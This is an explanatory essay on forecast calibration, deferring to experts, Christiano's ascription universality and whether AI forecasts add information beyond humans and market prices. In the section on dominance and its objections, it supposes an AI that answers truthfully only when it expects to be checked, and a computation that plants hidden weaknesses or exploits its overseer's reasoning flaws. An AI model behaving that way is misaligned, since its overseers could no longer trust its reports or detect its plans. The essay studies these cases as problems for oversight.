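A farmer can safely act on calibrated forecasts as if they were true probabilities, but real forecasts are only roughly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu describe calibration decision loss, the most that anyone can lose on average by taking the forecasts at face value rather than using them in the best possible way. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, this loss is between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. If the error is 5 percentage points and payoffs range from $0 to $100, the worst-affected decision maker loses between 25 cents and $10 per decision on average.

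Nobody can estimate this loss reliably from a sample. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example in which the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each exact forecast appears only once in any sample, so a rule written with hindsight can change every forecast to the outcome that occurred. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample is. Such a rule is like the trader in the first section whose arbitrary list of purchases happens to be right.

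Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit the loss of everyone who takes forecasts at face value and approach zero on large samples of calibrated forecasts. They therefore change how people use the forecasts. Roughly speaking, a decision maker rounds 61.3% to 60% before acting on it. Their new measure limits the loss of everyone who follows such a procedure, and one can estimate it from a sample with nearly the best possible accuracy.

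These results are for yes-or-no questions. For outcomes with many dimensions, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs that the number of rounds needed for calibration on arbitrary sequences can grow exponentially as the tolerance shrinks.

### Which class to choose

A larger class gives a stronger guarantee but takes longer to search for errors. Suppose a bank records 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. There are about 63 million ways to define a group by the answers to four of these facts, and a computer can check all of those groups one by one. With twenty facts, there are more than 10<sup>26</sup>. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so the bank would need three or four times as much, but checking the groups one by one would take about 10<sup>19</sup> times as long.

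The bank could instead use a learning algorithm that looks for any pattern in the errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration on a class is about as hard as a standard learning problem, that of finding a rule somewhat better than chance whenever the class contains a good one. Under common cryptographic assumptions, no method can solve this problem quickly for every class. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that works when we already have a routine for finding the best-fitting member of the class.

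The class also has to contain the right groups. In a variant of the bank's example, the repayment rate is 80% for applicants who are self-employed or under 30 but not both, 40% for those who are both, and 50% for those who are neither. The rate is then 60% among the self-employed, among those under 30, and among all 1,000 applicants, so a 60% forecast for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated on the two groups. But the two traits, like Alice's and Bob's coins, are informative only together, and a trader who checks both can gain 20 cents a ticket on 600 of the applicants.

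Every group in the class must also be definable from the recorded facts. Dwork and colleagues point out that a person's genome identifies her almost uniquely but does not reveal whether she will repay a loan. If the bank later records more facts, it can add groups based on them and keep correcting its current forecasts. The limit on total corrections still applies, because each correction still lowers the squared error.

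Human judgement is much harder to include. To make its forecasts efficient relative to its loan officers in this way, the bank would have to list every group of applicants that an officer could pick out. An officer may distrust an applicant without being able to explain why, or may know that the applicant's main customer is about to close. Experts can separate cases that no model in a class can distinguish. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found this for nearly 30% of patients in an X-ray task in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. The bank could record its officers' opinions as additional facts. Its guarantee would then cover traders who use the recorded opinions, but not an officer who later notices something new.

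## Being better informed, and when to defer

When the bank's program gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, a loan officer has to decide whether to believe the forecast. Philosophers treat this as a question about deferring to experts, where an expert can be a person, a program, or one's own better-informed future self. The simplest rule, which Haim Gaifman formalised in 1988, is that given an expert's probability of *p* for an event, your probability should also be *p*. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues call this rule and several like it Reflection in *Deference Done Better* (2021).

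Reflection is almost the same as the condition for an AI to be efficient relative to one person, E[*Y* | *p*, *I*<sub>1</sub>] = *p*, except that it concerns what she expects to happen rather than how often events really happen, given what she knows. She follows Reflection if she believes, rightly or wrongly, that the expert is efficient relative to her.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection fails when experts are unsure of their own standing. Suppose a patient knows that one of two doctors, Ada and Bo, is the expert (the better judge of her illness), but she doesn't know which. Ada is 70% sure that she is the expert, and Bo is 40% sure that Ada is. If the patient learns that the expert's opinions are Ada's, then under Reflection she should be 70% sure that Ada is the expert. But she has just learned that Ada is the expert, so she should be certain of it.

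Some philosophers have proposed a revised rule called New Reflection, which tells the patient to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that she herself is the expert. Ada would then be certain too, so the conflict disappears. Dorst and colleagues object that this rule is too weak. Suppose each doctor is 80% confident that the other one is the expert. The patient can still satisfy New Reflection, although she knows that the expert is wrong about who the expert is. If she has to bet $1 at even odds on which doctor is the expert, and lets the expert choose, she is certain to lose. If she picks a name herself, she breaks even on average.

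Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference through decisions. A person defers to an expert if, for every possible decision problem, she would rather let the expert's probabilities settle the choice than use her own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E[*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*.

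Here E is the person's own expectation. If she learns that the expert's estimate is high, hers must also be high, but it need not be the same. When the patient learns that Ada is the expert, her probability rises to 100%, which is allowed because it is above Ada's 70%.

With two doctors, Ada and Bo, the condition depends on how likely each person thinks it is that Ada is the expert. Ada's probability must be at least as high as Bo's, and the patient's must lie between them. A patient who starts at 50% can trust the expert if Ada says 70% and Bo says 40%, but not if Ada says 20% and Bo says 80%.

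If a person plans to switch to the opinions of an expert who fails Total Trust, somebody can make a Dutch book against her by offering one set of bets before the switch and another after it, so that she loses overall whatever happens. Nobody can do this if the expert meets the condition.

### A better score is not enough

Expecting a forecaster to score better than she would is not enough reason for the loan officer to defer to that forecaster. An example from Dorst and colleagues shows why. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on half of all days and a 40% chance on the others. A listener believes that it rains on 80% of the days with a 90% forecast and never on the days with a 40% forecast. Without hearing the forecast, she would give a 40% chance every day. She expects the forecaster's Brier score to be 0.165, much better than her own 0.24.

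But suppose the listener can buy a ticket for 85 cents that pays $1 if it rains. The forecaster would buy it after every 90% forecast and lose an average of 5 cents per ticket. The listener would never buy it if she decided alone, so she should not let the forecaster decide for her, even though she expects the forecaster to score better.

To make accuracy match deference, Dorst and colleagues require her to expect the expert's estimates to score better under every reasonable scoring rule, including rules for quantities such as the value of a bet. The standard is demanding, and anyone who thinks the Brier score is the only correct measure of accuracy would reject it. But it fits the earlier observation that changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasters.

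### Deferring to someone you could beat

Most experts deserve trust on only some questions. A weather service is worth following on rain but not on share prices. The forum post *local trust* shows that on a single subject, a person can have good reason to let a forecaster decide for her even if she can predict some of the forecaster's errors.

In its example, a forecaster gives a 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% chance of rain, and a listener who has not heard the forecast would put the chance at 40%. The listener thinks that it rains on 70% of the days when the forecaster says 75%, and on 75% of the days when the forecast is 75% or more. If it always rains after a 100% forecast, these figures imply that the forecaster says 75% five times as often as 100%.

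Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 72 cents. The forecaster would buy it whenever the forecast is 75% or more. Over six such days, the listener expects to lose 2 cents on each of the five days with a 75% forecast and gain 28 cents on the day with a 100% forecast, for a total gain of 18 cents, or 3 cents a ticket. If she decided without hearing the forecast, she would never buy, so she does better by letting the forecaster choose.

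She would do better still by hearing the forecast and deciding for herself, because she would then buy only after a 100% forecast and gain the full 28 cents. The forecaster is not efficient relative to her, since she can predict an error of 5 percentage points after every 75% forecast. Deferring to a forecaster can be better than deciding alone even without such efficiency. But to copy the forecast exactly, she must believe that the forecaster is efficient relative to her.

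### When one set of beliefs dominates another

So far a person has compared an expert's opinions with her own, but someone who supervises an AI may need to compare two sets of beliefs that are both held by others. For example, she might rely on a team of people, or on a debate between two AI systems before a human judge, to tell her whether another AI system is safe. She would like to know that the team or the debate is better informed than the system it examines.

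Paul Christiano proposed a definition in *Towards formalizing universality*. Let *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> be two sets of beliefs, each giving an estimate of every quantity, and let *E* be an observer's beliefs. Then *E*<sub>1</sub> *dominates* *E*<sub>2</sub>, from the observer's viewpoint, if

*E*[*X* | Φ] = *E*[*E*<sub>1</sub>[*X*] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every simple fact Φ about *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>. In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, her own estimate of *X* equals what she then expects *E*<sub>1</sub>'s estimate to be. If she learns that *E*<sub>1</sub> puts *X* at about 30 and *E*<sub>2</sub> puts it at about 60, she goes with 30.

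The facts have to be "simple" partly to avoid paradoxes. They can include that an estimate lies between 29 and 31, but not that it is exactly 30. Logical induction needed a similar restriction because some statements refer to their own prices.

Suppose Carla forecasts rain from a barometer, Erin from a satellite picture, and David from both. The four combinations of barometer reading and satellite picture are equally common, and the observer believes that David's forecast is right on average for each one.

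| Barometer | Satellite picture | Carla | Erin | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cloud | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Low | Clear | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| High | Cloud | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| High | Clear | 40% | 20% | 10% |

An observer who learns only that Carla says 60% estimates a 60% chance of rain, which is also the average of David's two possible forecasts, 90% and 30%. If the observer learns that David's forecast is higher than Carla's, both her estimate and the forecast she expects from David are 80%. Her estimate also equals the forecast she expects from David if she learns any other fact about these forecasts, so David dominates Carla on this question.

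Erin does not dominate Carla, even though Erin is calibrated and has a much better expected Brier score (0.16 against 0.24). When Erin says 80% and Carla says 40%, the observer estimates 70%, so Carla's forecast contains information that Erin's lacks. On those days, Carla could gain 10 cents a ticket by selling at Erin's price.

Christiano rejects defining "better informed" as "more accurate on every question" because nobody could achieve it. Even a person who learns a true fact will almost certainly move in the wrong direction on some other question. David knows everything Carla knows and more, but if it rains on a day when he says 30% and she says 60%, she was closer. In this example, Carla is closer on one day in five.

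Dominance also depends on how the beliefs were formed. Suppose two programs print the same number, but one calculates it and the other has a guess written into its code. An observer who knows this can reasonably trust only the program that calculates the number, even if the guess happens to be right.

### What a computation believes

To apply the definition to a computer program, we have to say what the program believes. If it answers questions in English, we can ask it. For other programs, Christiano lists several methods:

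- We can treat a chess program as trying to win, and work out which beliefs would make its moves sensible. It may "believe" that Black will win a certain line of play.
- We can look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If it prints 1 for the number 113,327, and would have printed 0 if that number were not prime, we can say that it "knows" the number is prime.
- We can apply either method to one part of a larger program.

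These methods can give different answers for the same program. Christiano does not choose between them. He requires a better-informed system to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method gives.

No single system can dominate every program, because there is always a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore considers a family of question-answering systems, with one member, written *A*[*C*], for each computation *C*. *A*[*C*] may use somewhat more resources than *C*, and in the practical versions it may also inspect *C*. For instance, the two sides in a debate might be able to inspect the internals of the neural network they are arguing about. The family is *ascription universal* if *A*[*C*] dominates *C* for every *C*. The name is an analogy to universal computers, which can run any other computer's programs with only a modest slowdown.

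This requirement is demanding. Suppose *C* answers questions about a room by simulating every atom in it, and its past answers have been right. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. *A*[*C*] has to translate those positions into facts about Alice and Bob. Christiano hopes that finding the translation is not much harder than finding the simulation was, but has no proof. The hardest cases are methods that work but that nobody understands.

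### Dominance and efficiency

A reader asked how *C* might trick *A*[*C*], and Christiano gave two examples. *C* might design a computer with a hidden weakness that lets an attacker take it over, or propose a plan that exploits a predictable flaw in *A*[*C*]'s reasoning, such as too much optimism about a certain kind of project. If *A*[*C*] dominates *C*, it would know about the weakness or the flaw. A commenter matched the hidden weakness to Yudkowsky's notion of instrumental efficiency relative to *C*, and the flaw in reasoning to his notion of epistemic efficiency.

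The match is close but not exact, because a forecaster's efficiency depends on the outcomes, while whether one set of beliefs dominates another depends on what an observer believes. We can test efficiency by letting members of the class bet. An observer fooled by a fraud may regard the fraud's forecasts as dominating everyone else's, even though anybody who keeps records could profit by betting against them. Conversely, a new and secretive forecaster may be efficient relative to everybody, but an observer with no reason to trust the forecasts would not regard them as dominating anything.

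Christiano accepts the weaker, subjective notion because our worry about an AI comes from expecting that something could go wrong. If *A*[*C*] dominates *C* from our viewpoint, we no longer expect *C* to trick *A*[*C*]. *C* could still succeed by luck, for instance by relying on an assumption that looks silly but turns out to be true.

### Objections to the definition

Dominance requires *E*<sub>1</sub> to know every fact that the observer knows. If the observer is thinking of a random number that nobody else could guess, her estimate of it will differ from *E*<sub>1</sub>'s, and the definition is not met. Efficiency has the same limitation, as with the employees who knew they were about to resign.

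A commenter suggested requiring only that, once the observer knows *E*<sub>1</sub>'s estimate of *X*, no further fact about the two sets of beliefs should change her estimate of *X*. Christiano replied with a counterexample, which can be restated with two sealed boxes of money. *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> both include the amounts, but the observer doesn't know them. She has secretly chosen the left box, and *X* is the amount in the box she chose. *E*<sub>1</sub> doesn't include her choice, so its estimate of *X* is the average of the two amounts. If she learns *E*<sub>2</sub>'s estimate for the left box, she knows *X* exactly. So the weaker condition fails too, even though *E*<sub>2</sub> contains nothing that *E*<sub>1</sub> lacks.

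The verdict therefore depends on who is judging. Engineers at Google may believe that their system is better informed than a program it checks, while a user who knows something the engineers don't may disagree. One response is to judge from a deliberately limited viewpoint, such as that of someone who knows little chemistry. A commenter objected that we have no reason to trust a viewpoint we know is worse than our own. Christiano thought a guarantee from such a viewpoint would still be good news, since the remaining dangers would mostly be ones a chemist could foresee. He agreed, however, that a better definition would avoid the problem.

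Nobody has defined a "reasonable" way to ascribe beliefs either, and Christiano calls this the largest informal gap. One commenter argued that we cannot deduce an agent's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how rational it is. Christiano replied that there need not be a correct answer. We could say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what pleases God, and this would be harmless because those beliefs contain no information that would make them hard to dominate. This reply deals with silly ascriptions but not with overly generous ones. If we said that a program that stores the axioms of arithmetic believes all their consequences, no system could dominate it. Christiano's informal rule is that the method of ascription must not do the hard work itself, such as deriving those consequences, but it is not clear how to make this rule precise.

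A system that tells the truth in order to gain trust poses a different problem. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 of an AI's answers and finds them all correct. The AI may always answer truthfully, or it may do so only when it expects her to check. Both hypotheses predict the same record, so if she started with odds of nine to one in favour of honesty, the odds are still nine to one after the thousandth answer. The AI might also be efficient relative to her on every question she can settle. A system could dominate such an AI only if it knew about the AI's plan, which the AI's answers do not reveal.

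### Reaching agreement by exchanging forecasts

When each party has information the other lacks, deferring to either one wastes some of it. A diagnostic program may have learned from far more patients than a doctor has seen, while the doctor can see how this patient reacts to touch. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two ideal reasoners start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. This result doesn't apply to real doctors and programs, because they are not ideal reasoners and do not start from the same probabilities.

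Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace these assumptions with a form of calibration. Each day the program states a forecast, the doctor replies with hers, the program revises its own, and they continue until their forecasts are within ε of each other. They then learn the outcome. The parties are *conversation calibrated* if each reply is right on average over the days when the same party gave that reply to the same forecast. For example, on days when the program forecasts 40% and the doctor replies 60%, the event must happen about 60% of the time.

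The proof that they soon agree works like the proof that multicalibration needs only a limited number of corrections. As long as the parties differ by more than ε on at least a fraction δ of days, each round lowers the average squared error by at least δε², so they can keep disagreeing this much for at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

The doctor and the model need at most 1,000 rounds to agree within 10 percentage points on 90% of days. That is too many for a real consultation, but it is a worst case, and every round in which they still disagree makes the forecasts more accurate. If they exchange only recommended treatments, Collina and colleagues reduce the limit to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1. Here ε measures how much benefit the parties think they would lose by following each other's advice. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any model's replies approximately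 calibrated in this sense, but the doctor has to meet the condition herself.

A doctor who repeats a calibrated program's forecast also meets this requirement. The two then agree at once, and the patient gains nothing from what the doctor knows. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rule this out in *Collaborative Prediction* with a stricter requirement. On the days with any given pair of forecasts, each party must forecast at least as well as every rule in a chosen class of rules based on that party's own observations.

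Even then, the parties may fail to combine what they know, as Alice and Bob did when each saw one coin and both said 50%. Collina, Gupta and colleagues prove that the parties do as well as the best rule in a class that uses both sets of observations, if the classes satisfy a *weak learning* condition. The condition is that whenever some joint rule beats a constant forecast, some rule that uses only one party's observations also beats it, even if only slightly. Linear rules, which add up the effects of separate clues, satisfy this condition. But the best linear rule for Alice's and Bob's coins is to say 50% every time, so the result doesn't guarantee that they will do any better than that.

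*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that such conditions are restrictive. The weak learning condition and a version of the earlier assumption that clues are substitutes each imply that the parties could solve their problem by exchanging a fixed number of bits, however much each has observed.

The result also depends on whether the parties exchange probabilities or only yes-or-no answers. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe a task in which Alice holds two clues and Bob holds one, and each clue matters only in combination with the ones before it. In one case, Alice's first clue leads her to say 70%. Bob combines this with his clue and says 55%. Alice can infer his clue from his answer, and with her second clue she arrives at 45%, the best forecast anyone could make from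 all three. If they exchange only "yes" or "no", both say yes, and Alice never learns that Bob was less confident than she was. With the numbers in this example, exchanging only yes or no leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

Shi and colleagues then tested pairs of language models on mazes, giving each model a different view of the same maze. When the models stated probabilities, they often did no better than when they only proposed moves. The researchers then corrected the stated probabilities using past results, and performance improved consistently across the models. They mention two known faults in language models that can distort the stated probabilities, overconfidence and a tendency to drift towards whatever the previous speaker said. A model that drifts in this way will reach agreement quickly, but its partner will learn little from it.

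## Are AI forecasts efficient relative to humans? Tests and results

Contests between AI and human forecasters show who is more accurate, but not whether the AI is efficient relative to the humans. That depends on whether the humans know anything that would improve the AI's forecasts. As with Erin's and Carla's rain forecasts, the more accurate forecaster can still make errors that the other could correct.

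### Why the winner can still learn from the loser

Suppose an AI and a political reporter each forecast whether bills will pass a state legislature. The AI relies on voting records, which are favourable for half of the bills. The reporter relies on legislators' staff, who say they are hopeful about half of the bills. The four combinations of voting records and staff opinion are equally common.

| Voting record | Staff | AI | Reporter | Bills that pass |
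|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Hopeful | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Favourable | Doubtful | 75% | 35% | 60% |
| Unfavourable | Hopeful | 25% | 65% | 40% |
| Unfavourable | Doubtful | 25% | 35% | 10% |

Both forecasters are calibrated, but the AI has the better Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.2275, and its forecast is closer to the outcome on three bills out of four. Even so, anyone who hears the reporter's forecasts can earn an average of 15 cents a bill by trading at the AI's price, buying a ticket when the reporter says 65% and selling one when the reporter says 35%. Someone who combined the two forecasts correctly would have a Brier score of 0.165.

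The correct combined forecast for a bill in the first row is 90%, higher than either forecaster's, because the two have independent reasons for optimism. Averaging their forecasts gives only 70%. Over all four rows, averaging lowers the Brier score only to 0.186, so a researcher who tested the reporter's value by averaging would find almost none.

### Testing for missing information

In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed fitting a straight line to a forecaster's record. If *p* is the forecast and *y* the outcome, the line is

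*y* = *a* + *bp*.

If nobody can predict the errors from the forecast alone, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A *b* below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. The AI in the example passes this test because it is calibrated. Economists often extend the test by checking whether the errors, *y* − *p*, depend on anything else people knew at the time. The AI fails the extended test because its forecasts are 15 percentage points too low on average when the staff are hopeful.

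This test needs a record of what people knew before the outcome, but people often cannot list what they know. If researchers choose the facts afterwards, they will find patterns that are not there, since about one in 20 irrelevant facts passes the usual 5% significance test by luck. A straight-line fit also misses facts that matter only in combination, like the two coins that Alice and Bob tossed.

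A person's forecast can stand in for that list. One forecast encompasses another when adding the second to the first gives no better prediction. To test this, we fit

*y* = *a* + *bp* + *cr*,

where *r* is the reporter's forecast, and see whether *c* is zero. In the example, *b* and *c* are both 1, so neither forecast encompasses the other. (Researchers usually fit the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, but the idea is the same.)

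The encompassing test is less reliable when the two forecasts are similar, for instance because the reporter has seen the AI's. We then cannot tell from the data which forecast deserves the weight, and *c* can vary a lot between samples. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) used this method to rank language models by how much they added to market prices, and repeated the ranking on random halves of the questions. The correlation between the rankings from the two halves averaged only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

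A more robust measure is how much the second forecast improves the fit. The incremental log-likelihood is

ΔLL = (1/*N*) [LL(*y* | *p*, *r*) − LL(*y* | *p*)],

where *N* is the number of questions. LL(*y* | *p*, *r*) is the total logarithmic score of the best-fitting formula that uses both forecasts, with a higher total being better, and LL(*y* | *p*) is the same for a formula that uses only the AI's. The unit is the nat, which just means that the logarithms are natural ones. The reporter adds 0.063 nats per bill. Because the logarithmic score tracks the growth of wealth, somebody who used both forecasts to bet at the AI's odds could increase her money by about 6.5% a bill, or 24-fold over 50 bills.

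Adding any second forecast, even a random number, improves the fit on the data used for fitting. With *N* questions, this spurious gain averages about 1/(2*N*) nats, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Researchers therefore have to subtract it or measure the gain on new questions. Even then, the measure is too noisy to rank individual forecasters. Vaticinus Research found a split-half correlation of only 0.09, so it used the measure only for large groups.

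Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that needs no formula for combining forecasts:

1. Pair cases that look the same to the algorithm.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the expert's two predictions if it lands heads.
3. Score the expert's predictions after the swaps.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and count how often the swapped predictions score at least as well as the real ones.

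If they almost never do, the expert knows something that the algorithm's data do not contain. In the example, we could pair bills that have the same AI forecast. Swapping the reporter's forecasts within each pair would worsen the reporter's Brier score from 0.2275 to about 0.25.

Alur, Laine and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They found evidence that doctors' admission decisions used information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. The X-ray study by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) develops the idea by sorting patients into groups whose members no model in a class can tell apart. If an expert's opinions predict outcomes within a group, the hospital knows to refer that group's patients to the expert.

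This approach needs cases that are alike. If the patients in a pair differ in age and the doctor reacts to age, the doctor can appear to have extra information even though the algorithm already knew their ages. Hospitals have thousands of similar patients, but no two elections are the same, and an AI that searches the news has no fixed list of facts on which to match them. Pairing questions by the AI's forecast avoids this problem. This tests whether people can improve on the forecast but not why, which is enough to test efficiency.

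All these tests need many resolved questions. The reporter's expected profit reaches twice its standard error after about 30 bills if the edge is 15 cents a ticket, but only after about 830 if the edge is 3 cents. The AI and the people also have to forecast at the same time. If the people forecast a week later, their whole advantage may come from the extra week of news.

### Scores against the best human forecasters

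Most published results concern accuracy alone. The best-known human comparison group is the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices.

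The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore do not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The institute considered parity more likely than an AI lead, because many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially.

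The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. A week after the announcement, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, although research shows that teams do better. It also thought that databases made many of the questions too easy, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

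The age of the human forecasts matters less than it seems to, at least on market questions. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains that the benchmark adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question. The superforecasters' result therefore measures how far they beat the market on 57 questions in 2024, and the AI systems' results measure the same thing on up to 3,076 later questions. The old result overstates how well superforecasters would do now if markets have since become harder to beat, and understates it if superforecasters have improved faster than markets. Only new human forecasts can settle this. The institute promised a new round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

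Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by running new contests. *FutureEval Spring Results* compares ten professional forecasters with ten bots on 99 questions that both groups answered in early 2026. Metaculus chose the bots by their performance on 198 other questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, which also addresses Good Judgment's complaint about forecasters working alone. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, and neither group saw the other's forecasts.

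For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' median probability to the professionals'. A score of zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the most recent figure. The third column below converts the scores into the probability that the bots gave to what happened.

| Season | Bots' score | Bots' probability compared with the professionals' | Statistically significant |
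|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The two latest results are too close to show which group forecasts better. For summer 2026 the two-sided p-value was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so a true gap of 5 points in either direction would fit the data. Individual professionals still did well, taking nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

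*AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much an AI's standing depends on which people it is compared with. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everybody, a simple bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd against 1,130 humans. It also placed 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Specialised systems did better. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the first two places in the most recent Cup before July, and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. De Neufville works with Preseen.

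None of these comparisons shows whether the professionals could have improved the bots' forecasts, but some results suggest they could. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones. If the two groups have different strengths, combining their forecasts should beat using either group's alone. But the samples are small, and forecasters who simply make independent mistakes would show some of the same pattern.

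Metaculus's forecasts would suit an encompassing test well, because the two groups forecast at about the same time, without seeing each other's answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the leading systems of 2026. Even this test would miss a lot, because with 99 yes-or-no questions, the professionals would need an edge of about 9 cents a ticket for their expected profit to reach twice its standard error.

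Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is another possible source of paired forecasts. It lists forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, but it has expert medians for only six events, and the forecasts date from different days.

### What AI forecasts add to market prices

There is more evidence on a related question, whether AI forecasts contain information that market prices do not already reflect. Prices are a demanding benchmark because traders can earn money by correcting them. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price with each market question, so a system can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

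In August 2026, Dominus compared each ForecastBench entry with the market, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly better. These counts are corrected for multiple testing, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

Dominus overstates the result by describing the 442 as having scored worse than the price they were given. The test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older price 0.0843. An entry that only repeated the price in its prompt would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the market in this test, and with enough questions it would count as a significant failure. In a fairer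 but less strict comparison, Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than the price in the prompt.

Two entries came close to beating the newer price. Cassi's system was better by 0.0220 (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median by 0.0173 (*p* = 0.017), but neither difference is significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that we can read these results without the correction, because others had singled out the two entries before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for doing so well on largely the same questions.

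The benchmark's organisers ran ordinary models of their own on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. Dominus reports the results on a scale where 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 if they had repeated the price unchanged, so their adjustments made it worse on average.

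The difference between 68.1 and 70.9 is about 0.017 on the Brier scale. As we saw at the start, a betting rule can earn at least half of any improvement in the Brier score, which here is about 0.9 cents a question. Somebody with no forecasting skill could make this profit by trading at the model's probabilities whenever they differed from the market's. So these models are not efficient relative to people who can look up a market price, unless the tolerance is about a cent or more.

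Vaticinus Research measured how much models' forecasts add to the price when the two are combined in the best way. Its June 2026 preprint covers 370,972 forecasts from 342 model configurations, made over 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026. The average gain was 0.0046 nats, and only 0.0012 after subtracting the spurious part. The gain did not grow as newer models arrived.

To check that the method could detect information, Vaticinus Research applied it to 23 superforecasters from the July 2024 round, who had answered 56 of the market questions between them. They added 0.091 nats on average. For a bettor, that is the difference between growth of 0.1% and 9.5% per question. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models −0.003. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.004 to 0.177, so superforecasters probably have information that the price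 doesn't reflect, but how much is very uncertain.

The superforecasters' advantage may also be partly due to timing. In Vaticinus Research's figures, their median forecast has a Brier score of 0.087 and the market 0.131, a lead of 0.044. In Dominus's figures, which use the market price on the due date, the scores are 0.083 and 0.100, a lead of 0.017. Vaticinus Research probably used a price from ten days earlier, so the superforecasters could read ten days of news that the price didn't reflect, in the same July that Donald Trump was shot during an election campaign. Many of the models had no access to news.

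Vaticinus Research mentions that the superforecasters' gain may instead have come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as the overpricing of longshots, without any private information. The company develops forecasting systems, so it may benefit from a finding that general-purpose models are not enough. But its data are public, and it concedes that its human result comes from a single round.

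The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because the models in the preprint mostly followed fixed prompts set by the benchmark's organisers, while systems like Cassi's do their own research. In the preprint, such outside entries added an estimated 0.0040 nats, but the effect almost disappears without their best round. A few of the best systems may still add as much to the price as superforecasters do.

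Both analyses measure what the AI adds to the market price. A test of the AI's efficiency would instead measure what people can add to the AI's forecast, which neither analysis does directly. The two measurements can give very different results. An AI that exactly copied an efficient price would add nothing to it, yet nobody could predict the AI's errors. An AI could also add a lot to the price and still miss what the reporter heard from the staff.

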